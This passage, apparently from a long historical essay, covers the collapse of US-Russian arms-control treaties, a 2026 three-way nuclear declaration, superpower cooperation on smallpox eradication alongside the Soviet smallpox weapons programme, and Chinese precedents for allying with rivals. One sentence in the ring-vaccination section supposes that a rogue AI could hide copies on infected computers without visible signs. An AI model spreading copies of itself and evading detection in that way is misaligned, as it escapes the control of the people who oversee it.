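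The ABM Treaty survived this, but in December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave it, saying that the country needed defences against smaller states such as North Korea and Iran. Russia responded by abandoning START II, a 1993 treaty that would have cut warheads further. China and Russia still object to the lifting of limits on missile defence. In a joint statement reported in ECNS's *China, Russia urge nuclear-weapon states to abandon Cold War mentality* (2025), they said that President Donald Trump's plan for a "Golden Dome" missile shield denied the inseparable link between offensive and defensive weapons, the principle on which the ABM Treaty had rested. Gulf Today (2026) reported that they criticised the plan again when Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in May 2026.

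The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019. It had accused Russia since 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, and its NATO allies agreed. Russia denied that the missile could fly more than 500 kilometres. The right to inspect had lapsed in 2001, so the two sides had no accepted way to settle the dispute. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, was free to build missiles that the United States could not. Russia's breach and China's rise both gave the United States reason to leave, and it is hard to say whether either would have been enough alone.

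### The end of New START

New START was the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. It took effect on 5 February 2011, after the US Senate approved it by 71 to 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016). At first it worked as intended. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* records that each side made all 18 of its permitted inspections in 2011. The two governments exchanged more than 2,300 notifications about their forces in just over a year. *New START expires*, on the Uzbek website buzb.uz, gives ten-year totals of more than 300 inspections and 25,000 notifications.

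The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. That year the first Trump administration held off extending New START while it tried to bring China into three-way talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. President Joe Biden agreed with Putin to extend it for five years two weeks after taking office in 2021. In August 2022, six months into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to admit American inspectors.

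Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending the treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, he said that Russia would return only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine, and that Britain and France would have to join arms control talks. He also complained that the West was asking to inspect Russian nuclear bomber bases that Ukrainian drones had just attacked, which he claimed they had done with Western help. This complaint is close to what Coe and Vaynman would predict, because the war had made information about the bases more dangerous to share. But his demands show that he was also using the treaty to pressure Washington over Ukraine.

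Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits but stopped sending data. The United States withheld its own data in return, according to the NTI, a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. For the treaty's last three years, each side could therefore check the other's compliance only with its own satellites and other intelligence. One critic quoted by the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL argued that Washington should not have observed the limits without inspections. This seems too strict, since satellites could still have revealed a large build-up of launchers, though not extra warheads on existing missiles.

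New START allowed only one extension and expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had proposed keeping its limits for a time, but Trump wrote that day that American experts should work instead on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" (Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What's Next?*, 2026). According to *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Washington refused because it did not want to limit its arsenal while Beijing was enlarging its own, and would accept a new agreement only if China took part.

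Accounts differ on whether anything informal replaced the treaty. In their arms control podcast, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. But Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source in August who said there was no dialogue, and by October the newspaper was reporting that there were no unwritten understandings either. If there was a deal, it seems to have produced no results. The 1971 agreement on accidents remains in force, as do a few others from the Cold War that help each side avoid misreading the other. They may have lasted longer than the arms limitation agreements because they do not limit anyone's weapons.

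### The Shenzhen declaration of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, and issued a joint declaration. The English text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), on the Chinese government's website, has four short points. In the last, the three leaders "reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and said their countries "will conduct a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The other points cover reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts.

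The three governments appear to have published the same text. The White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) came out on the same day and puts the United States first in its title. RIA Novosti's *Россия, США и Китай приняли декларацию по итогам трехсторонних переговоров* (2026) summarises the Kremlin's version under the same four headings. Ozimek's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (2026) found that the versions differ mainly in the order of the names.

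The sentence "A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" comes from Reagan, who was using it by 1982. He and Gorbachev put it in their joint statement at the end of the 1985 Geneva summit, where Reagan also talked about an invasion from space. Washington, Beijing and Moscow endorsed it together in 2026, as they had with Britain and France on 3 January 2022. Seven weeks after the 2022 statement, Russia invaded Ukraine, and Putin put his nuclear forces on higher alert.

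The promise of a dialogue is the newer part, but it has no date, agenda or named negotiators. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the leaders announced no plans for arms control talks. The article also reports that Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply.

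Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the 1985 statement with helping to prepare the way for the INF Treaty. But two other causes were probably more important. American and Soviet negotiators had already been meeting in Geneva for eight months when Reagan and Gorbachev issued the statement, and Gorbachev later agreed to let inspectors in. No such negotiations were under way in 2026. China still refuses to discuss three-way cuts because the American and Russian arsenals are much larger, though the Pentagon expects China to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030. The United States still refuses limits that exclude China.

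## The joint eradication of smallpox

While American and Soviet diplomats negotiated over missiles, doctors from both countries helped rid the world of smallpox, a disease that killed about a third of the people who caught it. In *A Pox on Your Narrative*, Manela describes the campaign as arguably the superpowers' most successful collaboration of the Cold War. He cites an estimate that smallpox killed 300 million people in the twentieth century, more than twice as many as all the century's wars.

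### Zhdanov's proposal

In May 1958, after a boycott of about ten years, the Soviet Union returned to the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO). Its delegate Viktor Zhdanov, a virologist and deputy health minister, proposed that the WHO eradicate smallpox worldwide. The assembly was meeting in Minneapolis, so he began with a letter in which Thomas Jefferson told Edward Jenner, the pioneer of vaccination, that future nations would know smallpox only from history.

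Zhdanov argued mainly that eradication would save money. The Soviet Union had used compulsory vaccination to stop smallpox from spreading at home by 1936, but travellers from Iran and Afghanistan kept bringing it back. Every country free of the disease had to keep vaccinating its people for as long as smallpox existed anywhere. A single campaign in the countries that still had it would cost less, and Zhdanov thought it could succeed within ten years. He offered 25 million doses of Soviet vaccine.

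Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, several of whom had run the campaign, wrote the WHO's official history, *Smallpox and its Eradication* (1988). Its chapter *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966* says that the WHO's first director-general had made a proposal like Zhdanov's in 1953. Delegates from the United States, Britain and other countries thought smallpox was a regional problem, and the idea lapsed. In 1959, however, the assembly voted unanimously for Zhdanov's plan, though it provided hardly any money. Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Re-assessing the Foundations*, stress how much diplomatic bargaining surrounded the plan.

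### Malaria or smallpox

The United States, the WHO's largest donor, already favoured another campaign, the eradication of malaria, which the WHO had taken up in 1955. That campaign relied on spraying the insecticide DDT and gave the Soviet Union no role, so Moscow saw it as a way to spread American influence. American delegates said nothing in support of the smallpox plan in 1958 or 1959. Before Khrushchev visited the United States in September 1959, American officials suggested inviting the Soviets to support the malaria programme instead.

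For several years the WHO's headquarters had one doctor and a secretary working on smallpox, and 28 professional staff working on malaria. The WHO spent 0.6% of its money on smallpox between 1960 and 1966. In 1965 a Soviet delegate complained that malaria was the organisation's "favourite daughter" and smallpox its foster child. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was sending India about 100 million doses of vaccine a year under a separate agreement.

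Seven years passed between the vote and the first serious budget, while smallpox was probably killing about two million people a year. Rivalry over credit caused part of this delay. Marcolino Candau, the WHO's director-general, also doubted that anyone could vaccinate the whole population of a region like the Amazon, and many scientists thought it impossible to eradicate any disease. China, not then a WHO member, eliminated smallpox on its own in about 1961, but the WHO could not confirm this until 1978.

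### Why Washington joined

By the mid-1960s mosquitoes were becoming resistant to DDT and the malaria campaign was failing. American epidemiologists had come to see smallpox as a better target. The war in Vietnam was also damaging the United States' image in poor countries, and President Lyndon Johnson needed a way to repair it. The United Nations had named 1965 International Cooperation Year, and on 18 May of that year Johnson announced that the United States would work with other countries to end smallpox by 1975.

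The commitment grew out of a smaller project. American doctors had been vaccinating children against measles in West Africa. The US Communicable Disease Center (CDC) argued that governments there could not afford to continue once American aid stopped, whereas eradicating smallpox would bring a lasting benefit. In November 1965 the White House announced a campaign against both diseases in 18 African countries.

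Johnson presented the plan abroad as a way to rise above the Cold War. At home, one of his officials called disease and poverty the best breeding place for communism, and said that helping sick people would win them over. According to its publisher, Reinhardt's *The End of a Global Pox* treats the campaign as an exercise of American power. This is compatible with Manela's interpretation, because the two superpowers were competing for influence in the same countries and each hoped to gain some by fighting smallpox.

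The United States would save money and lives as well. According to *The Global Eradication of Smallpox*, routine vaccination was killing six to eight American children a year by 1971, although Americans were by then very unlikely to be exposed to smallpox. Washington still tried to limit what it paid. In May 1966 Candau asked the assembly for $2.4 million for smallpox the following year. French and American delegates proposed lower limits on the WHO's budget, but poorer countries outvoted them. The full budget passed by a few votes, the narrowest margin in the organisation's history.

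### How the campaign worked

The intensified campaign began in January 1967 under Donald A. Henderson, an American epidemiologist from the CDC. He ran it from the WHO in Geneva but remained on the US payroll. The Soviets had wanted a Russian in charge because they had started the programme. Henderson recalled that the Soviet official Dmitry Venediktov later told him, "we have checked you out and are now confident that you are honest". Venediktov promised full support, though he could guarantee vaccine for only one year at a time.

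The Soviet Union gave about 1.4 billion doses directly to countries with smallpox between 1958 and 1979, and almost 300 million more through the WHO. The United States gave about 190 million, mostly to countries in West and Central Africa. Soviet factories supplied more than four-fifths of the roughly two billion doses used. They freeze-dried the vaccine, which kept it potent in hot places without refrigeration.

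International aid to the campaign totaled $98 million. About a third came from the budgets of the WHO and other international bodies. The United States was the largest donor to these bodies and gave another $25 million directly. The countries that had smallpox probably spent about twice as much as foreign donors combined, and they supplied most of the more than 150,000 field workers.

The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80% of people in the affected countries, and in 1964 a WHO committee raised the target to 100%. India had already shown the weakness of this approach. It recorded vaccinations equal to more than 80% of its population, but vaccinators had treated some people repeatedly and invented some of the figures, so smallpox continued to spread.

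Henderson's team therefore added surveillance, the systematic search for new cases. When someone reported a case, a team isolated the patient, found all the patient's contacts, and vaccinated them and the people living around them. This is known as ring vaccination. The team also looked for the person who had infected the patient and repeated the procedure around that person. In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, did not have enough vaccine for everyone, so he used this method and stopped an outbreak after vaccinating only a small part of the local population.

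Ring vaccination worked because smallpox was relatively easy to find and contain. It had no animal host, people spread it only once they were ill, and the rash was easy to recognise. Survivors could not catch it again, and vaccination soon after exposure usually prevented severe illness. A rogue AI could be much harder to find, since a copy on an infected computer might show no visible signs.

The virologist Frank Fenner and colleagues list about 132,000 reported cases for 1967, when 31 countries still had smallpox. Campaign staff later estimated that governments had been reporting only about 1% of cases, which would put the true number near 13 million. Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, caught the last natural case in October 1977 and recovered. Somalia was at war with Ethiopia at the time, and Moscow was switching its support from Somalia to Ethiopia. In 1978 a photographer at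 the medical school in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox that had probably escaped from a laboratory there. An international commission chaired by Fenner certified the eradication in December 1979, and the World Health Assembly declared it in May 1980.

### Why the rivals could work together

In fighting smallpox, neither superpower had to worry that the other would make a separate peace with the enemy or, it seemed, that the other would gain more from cooperating. Inspectors checked the results in countries such as Somalia and Bangladesh, where anyone could see whether a district still had smallpox patients. Verification therefore did not expose the superpowers' secrets, as inspecting missile factories did in nuclear arms control.

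The work also needed little coordination between the rivals. American teams concentrated on West and Central Africa while Soviet vaccine went mainly to Asia, and neither country's staff had to take orders from the other's. Laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta shared the analysis of specimens from the field. Henderson met the American and Soviet delegations each year before the assembly and had diplomats from both countries press governments that were falling behind.

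Some lots of Soviet vaccine were of poor quality. The WHO had insisted since 1958 that donated vaccine meet its standards, so the campaign did not have to rely on Soviet assurances that the vaccine was good. Henderson raised the problems privately with Soviet officials and told his staff not to discuss them openly, which let the Soviet Union correct its mistakes without embarrassment.

Manela argues that the WHO mattered most as a neutral place to work and as a body that both rivals could credit when neither would credit the other. He adds that political leaders largely ignored the programme after approving it, which left officials such as Henderson and Venediktov free to solve problems between themselves. The seven lost years support his point about credit, because the campaign struggled while Washington saw it as a Soviet project.

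CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, written for a joint project with the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, treats the case as a model for cooperation between the United States and China. But the Soviet Union was developing smallpox as a weapon throughout the campaign, which seriously complicates the case's use as a model.

### The evidence for a smallpox weapon

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. Within about two years, Soviet leaders decided to expand theirs and to use genetic engineering to make more effective strains, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Russia's president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme, but officials under Vladimir Putin have since claimed that it was purely defensive.

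Zilinskas says that all contemporary documents on the offensive programme remain classified, but a few papers have reached the West. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) draws on the files of Vitaly Kataev, a Communist Party official, which include a letter that Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, wrote to Gorbachev in May 1990. Zaikov acknowledged in it that Soviet institutes had developed biological weapons. The letter is strong evidence of the programme as a whole, but the evidence that the programme included smallpox comes mainly from insiders' accounts.

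Some of those insiders never defected. Bakyt Atshabar, the director of a Kazakh disease institute, learned from two of them that smallpox was among the agents tested on Vozrozhdeniye Island, in the Aral Sea. One had been chief of staff of the Soviet test site there, and the other had headed a biotechnology centre. Atshabar's account appears in the foreword to *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002). The retired general Pyotr Burgasov also spoke publicly of smallpox tests.

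The most alarming claims come from Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian part of the programme, who moved to the United States in 1992. In *Biohazard* (1999) he wrote that the army kept at least twenty tons of smallpox ready for use, and that the strain came from India, where Soviet doctors were helping with eradication. He also said the military became more interested in smallpox after 1980 because countries that stopped vaccinating were losing their immunity.

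Alibek knew Biopreparat's work at first hand, but he had learned much of what he said about the army's stocks from others. Zilinskas notes that even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about the highest-level decisions. No public document confirms the twenty tons. There is much better evidence that the Soviet Union worked on smallpox as a weapon, since people from different parts of the programme have said so, including some who stayed in the former Soviet Union.

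### The outbreak at Aralsk

Between August and October 1971, ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, and three died. The Soviet authorities quarantined the city, vaccinated its people and stopped the outbreak. They did not report it to the WHO, although international rules required them to. The outbreak became widely known only in 2002, when Tucker and Zilinskas published a translation of the secret Soviet medical report, which Atshabar had given them.

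The first patient was a fisheries scientist who had been on a research boat in the Aral Sea. The Soviet report suggested that she had caught smallpox in one of the ports where the boat stopped, or that the disease had come overland from Afghanistan. The overland explanation is weak because nobody reported cases in the Soviet republics between Afghanistan and Aralsk. The port explanation doesn't explain how the virus reached those ports, in a country that had not recorded an imported outbreak for ten years.

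Burgasov gave another explanation in a Moscow newspaper in 2001. As RFE/RL reported, he said the military had been testing a strong strain of smallpox on the island and that the boat had come within 15 kilometres of it. Burgasov was the Soviet Union's chief public health physician at the time, and he had little to gain by blaming his own side. But he was speaking thirty years later, and no record of a test has emerged.

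Atshabar considers the test site the most likely source, while Tucker and Zilinskas say only that the outbreak could have begun there. The American physician Alan Zelicoff interviewed the first patient and concluded that a test had infected her, though Relias Media's *Fear of airborne smallpox is behind push to vaccinate* calls his analysis partly speculative. Rigdon and Fricker call the evidence for a weapons test circumstantial. A test is probably the best explanation, but it remains unproven.

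Moscow certainly kept silent about the outbreak, but this does not prove that there was a test, since Soviet officials often hid epidemics to protect the country's image. Either way, the government that had proposed eradication was hiding an outbreak from the organisation in charge of the eradication effort. By then the superpowers were acting on a joint plan, the fourth level of cooperation, but one of them was failing to give warning, which is the second level.

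### The Biological Weapons Convention

In 1971 no treaty banned making or testing biological weapons, so a weapons test at Aralsk would not have violated any such ban. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only their use. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile them. The Soviet Union signed the convention on the first day and was one of its three depositary governments.

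The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Moscow therefore risked little by continuing its programme. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's renunciation was a trick and the Americans must have a secret programme too. They may have sincerely believed this, but it also gave them a convenient reason to carry on.

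An accident exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In "The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979" (1994), Matthew Meselson and colleagues mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow band downwind of a military laboratory. Their evidence does not depend on defectors or secret papers. The United States publicly raised its suspicions in March 1980, two months before the World Health Assembly celebrated the end of smallpox.

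### Cooperation without trust

Most of the Soviet doctors who fought smallpox probably worked in good faith and never met the soldiers who made weapons from it, because the weapons programme was very secret. But some senior people were involved in both efforts. Igor Domaradsky, a Soviet weapons scientist who stayed in Russia, wrote in his memoir *Biowarrior* (2003) that Zhdanov chaired the secret scientific council that advised the weapons programme in the 1970s. Burgasov, who knew about the tests, was also in charge of preventing epidemics.

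Henderson came to trust individual Soviet officials, which helped the campaign. He later named only one real failure in its superpower collaboration, a Soviet co-author's refusal to let the final report quote the dissident novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. Manela finds from the archives that relations were more fragile than Henderson remembered. The campaign did not need the two governments to trust each other, because its success depended on vaccine quality and the end of cases in each country, and WHO staff could check both without knowing Soviet military plans.

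Eradication was therefore easier to exploit against a partner than it had seemed. The United States stopped routine vaccination in 1972, and most of the world had followed by the early 1980s, so each year more people were vulnerable to the virus. The Soviet public was losing its immunity too, but Moscow had shown that it could produce vaccine on an enormous scale. It probably did not propose eradication in 1958 to gain this advantage. Its stated reasons were good, and it could not have known that the campaign would succeed. But success made a smallpox weapon more dangerous, and the Soviet government kept working on one.

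American officials who judged Soviet intentions by the smallpox campaign would have been badly misled. They could have learned from it how the Soviet Union would behave towards a disease that threatened everyone, but almost nothing about what it would do in secret.

The last known stocks of the virus are in two laboratories authorised by the WHO, one in the United States and one in Russia. According to Not Even Past, the two governments have repeatedly postponed destroying them, arguing that scientists need live virus to develop new medicines. Each government also has reason to keep its stock because it cannot be sure that the other, or some third country, has no hidden supply.

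## Two Chinese precedents: the united front against Japan and the alignment with Washington against Moscow

Chinese leaders have twice worked with a rival against a common enemy. In 1937 Mao Zedong's Communists suspended a ten-year civil war with Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government to fight Japan. From 1971 Mao, by then China's ruler, aligned the country with the United States against the Soviet Union, although Chinese and American troops had fought each other in Korea twenty years earlier. A Chinese leader asked to unite against a new enemy would probably think of these cases before the alliance against Hitler.

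### The kidnapping at Xi'an

Chiang broke with the Communists in April 1927, when his troops and their gangster allies killed large numbers of them in Shanghai. Even after Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, he fought the Communists first, arguing that China had to be united before it could fight a foreign power. By the end of 1936 he had driven what remained of the Red Army into the poor north-west and was preparing a final campaign against it.

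That campaign depended on Zhang Xueliang, whose soldiers came from Manchuria and wanted to win it back from Japan. On 12 December 1936, while Chiang was in Xi'an to press Zhang to move faster, Zhang and another general, Yang Hucheng, arrested Chiang and demanded that he end the civil war. The Communists first considered putting Chiang on trial. Stalin wanted him alive, because a leaderless China could not keep Japanese armies busy, and Moscow told the Communists to seek a peaceful settlement. Mao's negotiator, Zhou Enlai, went to Xi'an, and on 25 December Chiang flew home, having promised to stop the campaign but signed nothing. Zhang went with him and spent about half a century in detention.

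The kidnapping at Xi'an did less to create the united front than its fame suggests. Chiang's envoys had already been talking to the Communists in secret, and the two sides reached a formal agreement only after Japan began a full-scale invasion in July 1937. But without the kidnapping, Chiang's final campaign against the Communists would probably have gone ahead, and there might have been no Communist army left to ally with.

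### Two armies under one flag

In September 1937 the Nationalists published a statement in which the Communists promised to stop trying to overthrow the government, stop seizing landlords' land and put the Red Army under national command. In return, the government tolerated a Communist-run region around Yan'an and paid for three divisions, or 45,000 men, which it renamed the Eighth Route Army. Communist guerrillas who had stayed in the south became the New Fourth Army, with about 10,000 men.

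Chiang wanted to place his own officers in these units, but the Communists refused. He therefore had no reliable way to monitor or control the units, and the single command was mainly nominal. The two sides fought to a common plan for a few weeks that autumn in Shanxi province, where the Eighth Route Army raided Japanese supply lines while Nationalist troops held the front. Afterwards the Communists worked mostly behind Japanese lines, organising villages that the Japanese had overrun but could not garrison.

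This division of labour made military sense, but it also meant that whichever army controlled a village would probably govern it after the war. By 1939 the two armies were fighting each other over villages, and Chiang's troops were blockading Yan'an.

### The New Fourth Army incident

In October 1940 part of the New Fourth Army defeated a larger Nationalist force in Jiangsu province. The government then ordered all Communist troops to move north of the Yellow River. The army's headquarters column of about 9,000 did not set off until January 1941, after the deadline, and marched south first. The government took this as defiance, while the Communists said the direct route was too dangerous. Around 80,000 Nationalist troops surrounded the column near Maolin, in Anhui province, and fought it from 7 to 13 January. They killed or captured about 7,000 men.

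The Communists called it a planned ambush. Chiang had told his commander in December to use force if the army missed its deadline, which supports part of their charge. But the column gave him an avoidable pretext by starting late and taking an odd route.

Neither side formally ended the united front. Moscow, which was arming Chiang and wanted China to keep fighting Japan, urged restraint, and Mao gave up the idea of a military counter-attack. The government dissolved the New Fourth Army and stopped paying the Communist forces. The Communists rebuilt the army within days, and by 1947 it had nearly 300,000 men. An open break would have helped Japan and alienated foreign governments that both sides needed, so they kept up the appearance of an alliance after they had mostly stopped cooperating.

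### Saving strength for the civil war

Each side accused the other of leaving it to fight Japan alone. Nationalists claimed that Mao had told his troops to devote 70% of their effort to expansion, 20% to dealing with the Nationalists and 10% to fighting Japan. This claim came from a Communist defector, and no Communist document confirms it. The diary of Pyotr Vladimirov, a Soviet agent in Yan'an, also describes Communists avoiding battle, but Moscow published it in the 1970s while trying to discredit Mao.

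Better evidence comes from Yang Kuisong, a historian in mainland China, whose chapter in *The Battle for China* (2011) draws on party documents. Mao insisted from 1937 on dispersed guerrilla warfare, partly to preserve his forces, but his commanders did not always comply. In August 1940 Peng Dehuai began a large offensive against railways and Japanese posts in north China. The Japanese responded with savage reprisals against the villages that supported his troops. Party critics later faulted Peng for revealing the army's strength.

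By their own figures, the Nationalists suffered about 3.2 million military casualties and the Communists about 580,000. The Nationalists carried the greater burden, but they also had a far larger army, so the gap does not prove that the Communists shirked. Chiang also held back troops, keeping several hundred thousand men around Yan'an. In 1943 he rejected a proposal from the American general Joseph Stilwell to use them, along with the Communists, against Japan. After Pearl Harbor both sides could expect the United States to defeat Japan, so each had more reason to save its troops for a later war with the other.

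Japan tried to divide its Chinese opponents further. In December 1938 Wang Jingwei, one of the most senior Nationalists, left Chiang to seek peace, and from 1940 he headed a government in Nanjing under Japanese control. Chiang and Mao both had indirect contacts with the Japanese or their collaborators, but they never followed Wang because, like Stalin, they faced an enemy that made surrender unattractive.

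When Japan surrendered in August 1945, the Nationalist and Communist armies raced to take over the land it had held. American ships and aircraft moved Nationalist troops to the cities of the north and east, while the Soviet army in Manchuria let Communist forces collect Japanese weapons. The American general George Marshall arranged a ceasefire in January 1946, and in February the two sides agreed to merge their armies into 50 Nationalist and 10 Communist divisions. Neither side could safely give up its troops first, because it would then have had only its rival's word to protect it. By the summer they were again at war across the country. The Communists won in 1949, and Chiang's government retreated to Taiwan.

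### A nearer enemy

Mao allied with the Soviet Union in 1950 but had quarrelled with it by the early 1960s. In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought over Zhenbao, a small island in the Ussuri river. Yang Kuisong, in "The Sino-Soviet Border Clash of 1969" (2000), concludes that the Chinese planned the first ambush as a limited warning and that the strength of the Soviet response frightened Mao. Documents collected by Burr (2001) show that some American officials thought Moscow might attack Chinese nuclear sites. In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to such an attack. Kennedy had asked Khrushchev about action against China's nuclear programme six years earlier.

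Mao asked four marshals to study the danger. They advised him to "play the American card", according to the National Security Archive's *History Declassified* (2004). The United States was the stronger power, but the Soviet Union shared a long border with China and was building up its army there. Their advice therefore fits Walt's balance-of-threat theory better than a theory based on power alone. President Richard Nixon wanted help leaving Vietnam and a way to put pressure on Moscow. His adviser Henry Kissinger flew secretly to Beijing from Pakistan in July 1971, and Nixon followed in February 1972.

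### Setting Taiwan aside

The United States still recognised Chiang's government on Taiwan as the government of China and had a treaty to defend it. In the Shanghai Communiqué of February 1972, Washington acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait considered Taiwan part of China, and said it did not challenge this, but did not say it agreed. It also stated its interest in a peaceful settlement and its ultimate aim of withdrawing American forces from the island.

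Nixon went further in private, telling Zhou that the United States would not support any Taiwanese independence movement, according to the declassified records examined in Burr's *Nixon's Trip to China* (2003). Kissinger later claimed that Zhou had spent very little time on Taiwan, but the records show that Kissinger and Nixon went to some length to reassure Zhou about it.

Having a common enemy in the Soviet Union made it easier for Washington and Beijing to wait on Taiwan. According to American military records published by the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, China had by 1973 turned its forces from the south and east towards the Soviet border, which reduced the threat to Taiwan. Washington could then prepare to withdraw troops from the island at less risk.

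A dispute over Taiwan nearly stopped the two countries from establishing full diplomatic relations. A day before the announcement in December 1978, American officials discovered that Deng Xiaoping, China's new leader, thought the United States had agreed to end arms sales to Taiwan for good, when it meant to pause them for a year. Deng was furious but postponed the dispute and went ahead, reserving the right to raise arms sales again, according to China-US Focus' *Strategic Collaboration against Soviet Expansionism* (2021). In the State Department's *Telegram From the Liaison Office in China to the Department of State*, Deng tells American senators in January 1979 that he can't give up the right to use force, because Taiwan would then have no reason to talk, but that Taiwan's social system could continue for a century if its people wished.

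### Secrets for Beijing

Kissinger used intelligence to win Chinese confidence. At a CIA apartment in New York on 10 December 1971, he gave the Chinese ambassador, Huang Hua, a file on the Soviet Union. "You don't need a master spy. We give you everything," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In the Cold War Trenches With Kissinger and His Adversaries* (1999). The following month, his deputy offered Zhou an assessment of the Soviet threat to China and asked for nothing in return.

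On 23 February 1972 Kissinger briefed Marshal Ye Jianying, one of the four who had advised Mao. He described the Soviet divisions, aircraft and missiles near the Chinese border and gave the explosive power of some of the warheads. He said that even the intelligence officials who had prepared the material did not know he was sharing it. Washington was negotiating the SALT agreements with Moscow at the time, and a leak could have damaged the talks. That risk made the briefing better evidence of American intentions than Nixon's promise in the same week to oppose Soviet aggression against China. According to Burr, Kissinger's staff had once looked into how the United States could respond to such aggression and had come up with only a United Nations resolution.

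Beijing found it risky to accept help. In November 1973 Kissinger offered Zhou further assistance against the Soviet Union, including a direct line for American warnings of an attack. Gao Wenqian, a former party archivist, writes in *Zhou Enlai: The Last Perfect Revolutionary* (2007, translated from Chinese) that Mao then had the leadership denounce Zhou for weakness towards the Americans. China never accepted the line, and in October 1975 it also refused Kissinger's usual briefing. By then Mao suspected that Washington was using China to get a better deal from the Soviet Union, and he accused Kissinger of "leaping to Moscow by way of our shoulders". Either partner could negotiate separately with Moscow, and the Americans were doing so openly.

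### The listening stations

Early in 1979, the Iranian revolution closed two American stations that had monitored Soviet missile tests. Washington needed a replacement, partly to check whether Moscow was keeping its arms control agreements. The mountains of Xinjiang, in China's far west, were close to the Soviet test sites.

Jane Perlez reported in NPR Illinois' *Shared secrets* (2022) that Deng settled the matter during a secret visit to CIA headquarters on his last night in Washington early that year. Her account relies on CIA sources and Robert Gates, who later directed the agency, because the CIA has not released its records. The main facts are better supported, because American officials admitted the cooperation to the press in June 1981. According to ThePrint, an Indian news site, the stations were at Qitai and Korla and monitored tests at Tyuratam and Saryshagan, in Soviet Kazakhstan.

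Time reported that American technicians installed the equipment, trained the Chinese staff who ran it, and returned only for occasional maintenance. China gained technology it could not have bought, and the United States could monitor the tests. The two countries did not need to share a purpose to cooperate. Deng told the senators that the Soviet Union would not be bound by any agreement, yet he let the Americans use Chinese territory to help verify one.

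### Technology and burden-sharing

In August 1979 Vice-President Walter Mondale brought Deng a list of concessions, set out in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. They included up to $2 billion in credit, "friendly country" status, and licences for equipment to enhance infrared sensor data, equipment Washington had not allowed the Soviet Union to buy. Deng thanked him and said the concessions were not entirely sufficient.

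Peng (2020), in *Deng Xiaoping and Jimmy Carter*, draws on Chinese, American and Russian sources to argue that Deng cooperated against Moscow mainly to obtain technology. He says Deng wanted to modernise the army and gain an advantage over Taiwan. This explains Deng's bargaining well, but not why the alignment began under Mao, who received little American technology. Deng also told US senators that industry, agriculture and science would get most of the money, ahead of defence.

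The two governments also disagreed about whom Moscow threatened more. In January 1980, two weeks after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, Deng told Defense Secretary Harold Brown that the Soviet forces in the east were mainly there to oppose the United States and Japan. Brown replied that the real threat to China was on its own border. Each had reason to portray the other as the main target, because the main target could be expected to do more. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that they nevertheless agreed on parallel actions to help the Afghan resistance, which Deng hoped would trap the Soviet army in a "quagmire".

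Brown offered military equipment such as radar, but no weapons, and Deng complained that the technology transfer was too narrow. China declined to support American sanctions on Iran, where militants were holding American diplomats hostage. "They always want others to act," President Jimmy Carter wrote on a telegram reporting that Beijing would abstain.

### The alignment weakens

Washington worried that Beijing and Moscow would settle their quarrel. Some in the American debate argued that a settlement would free Soviet forces for Europe and the Middle East, according to the Congressional Research Service (1981). Ronald Reagan's plans to sell advanced weapons to Taiwan made a settlement more likely. In August 1982 he agreed to reduce the sales gradually, without setting an end date, and China began describing its foreign policy as independent of both superpowers. Soviet leaders were also seeking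 better relations by then, and Deng wanted a quiet border while he rebuilt the economy.

The cooperation continued, and in some ways grew, after China had distanced itself politically from Washington. A directive that Reagan approved in April 1984 still cited "the common threat posed by the USSR", and the first significant contract for military equipment followed in July, according to the Nautilus Institute. By then both governments also valued their trade with each other.

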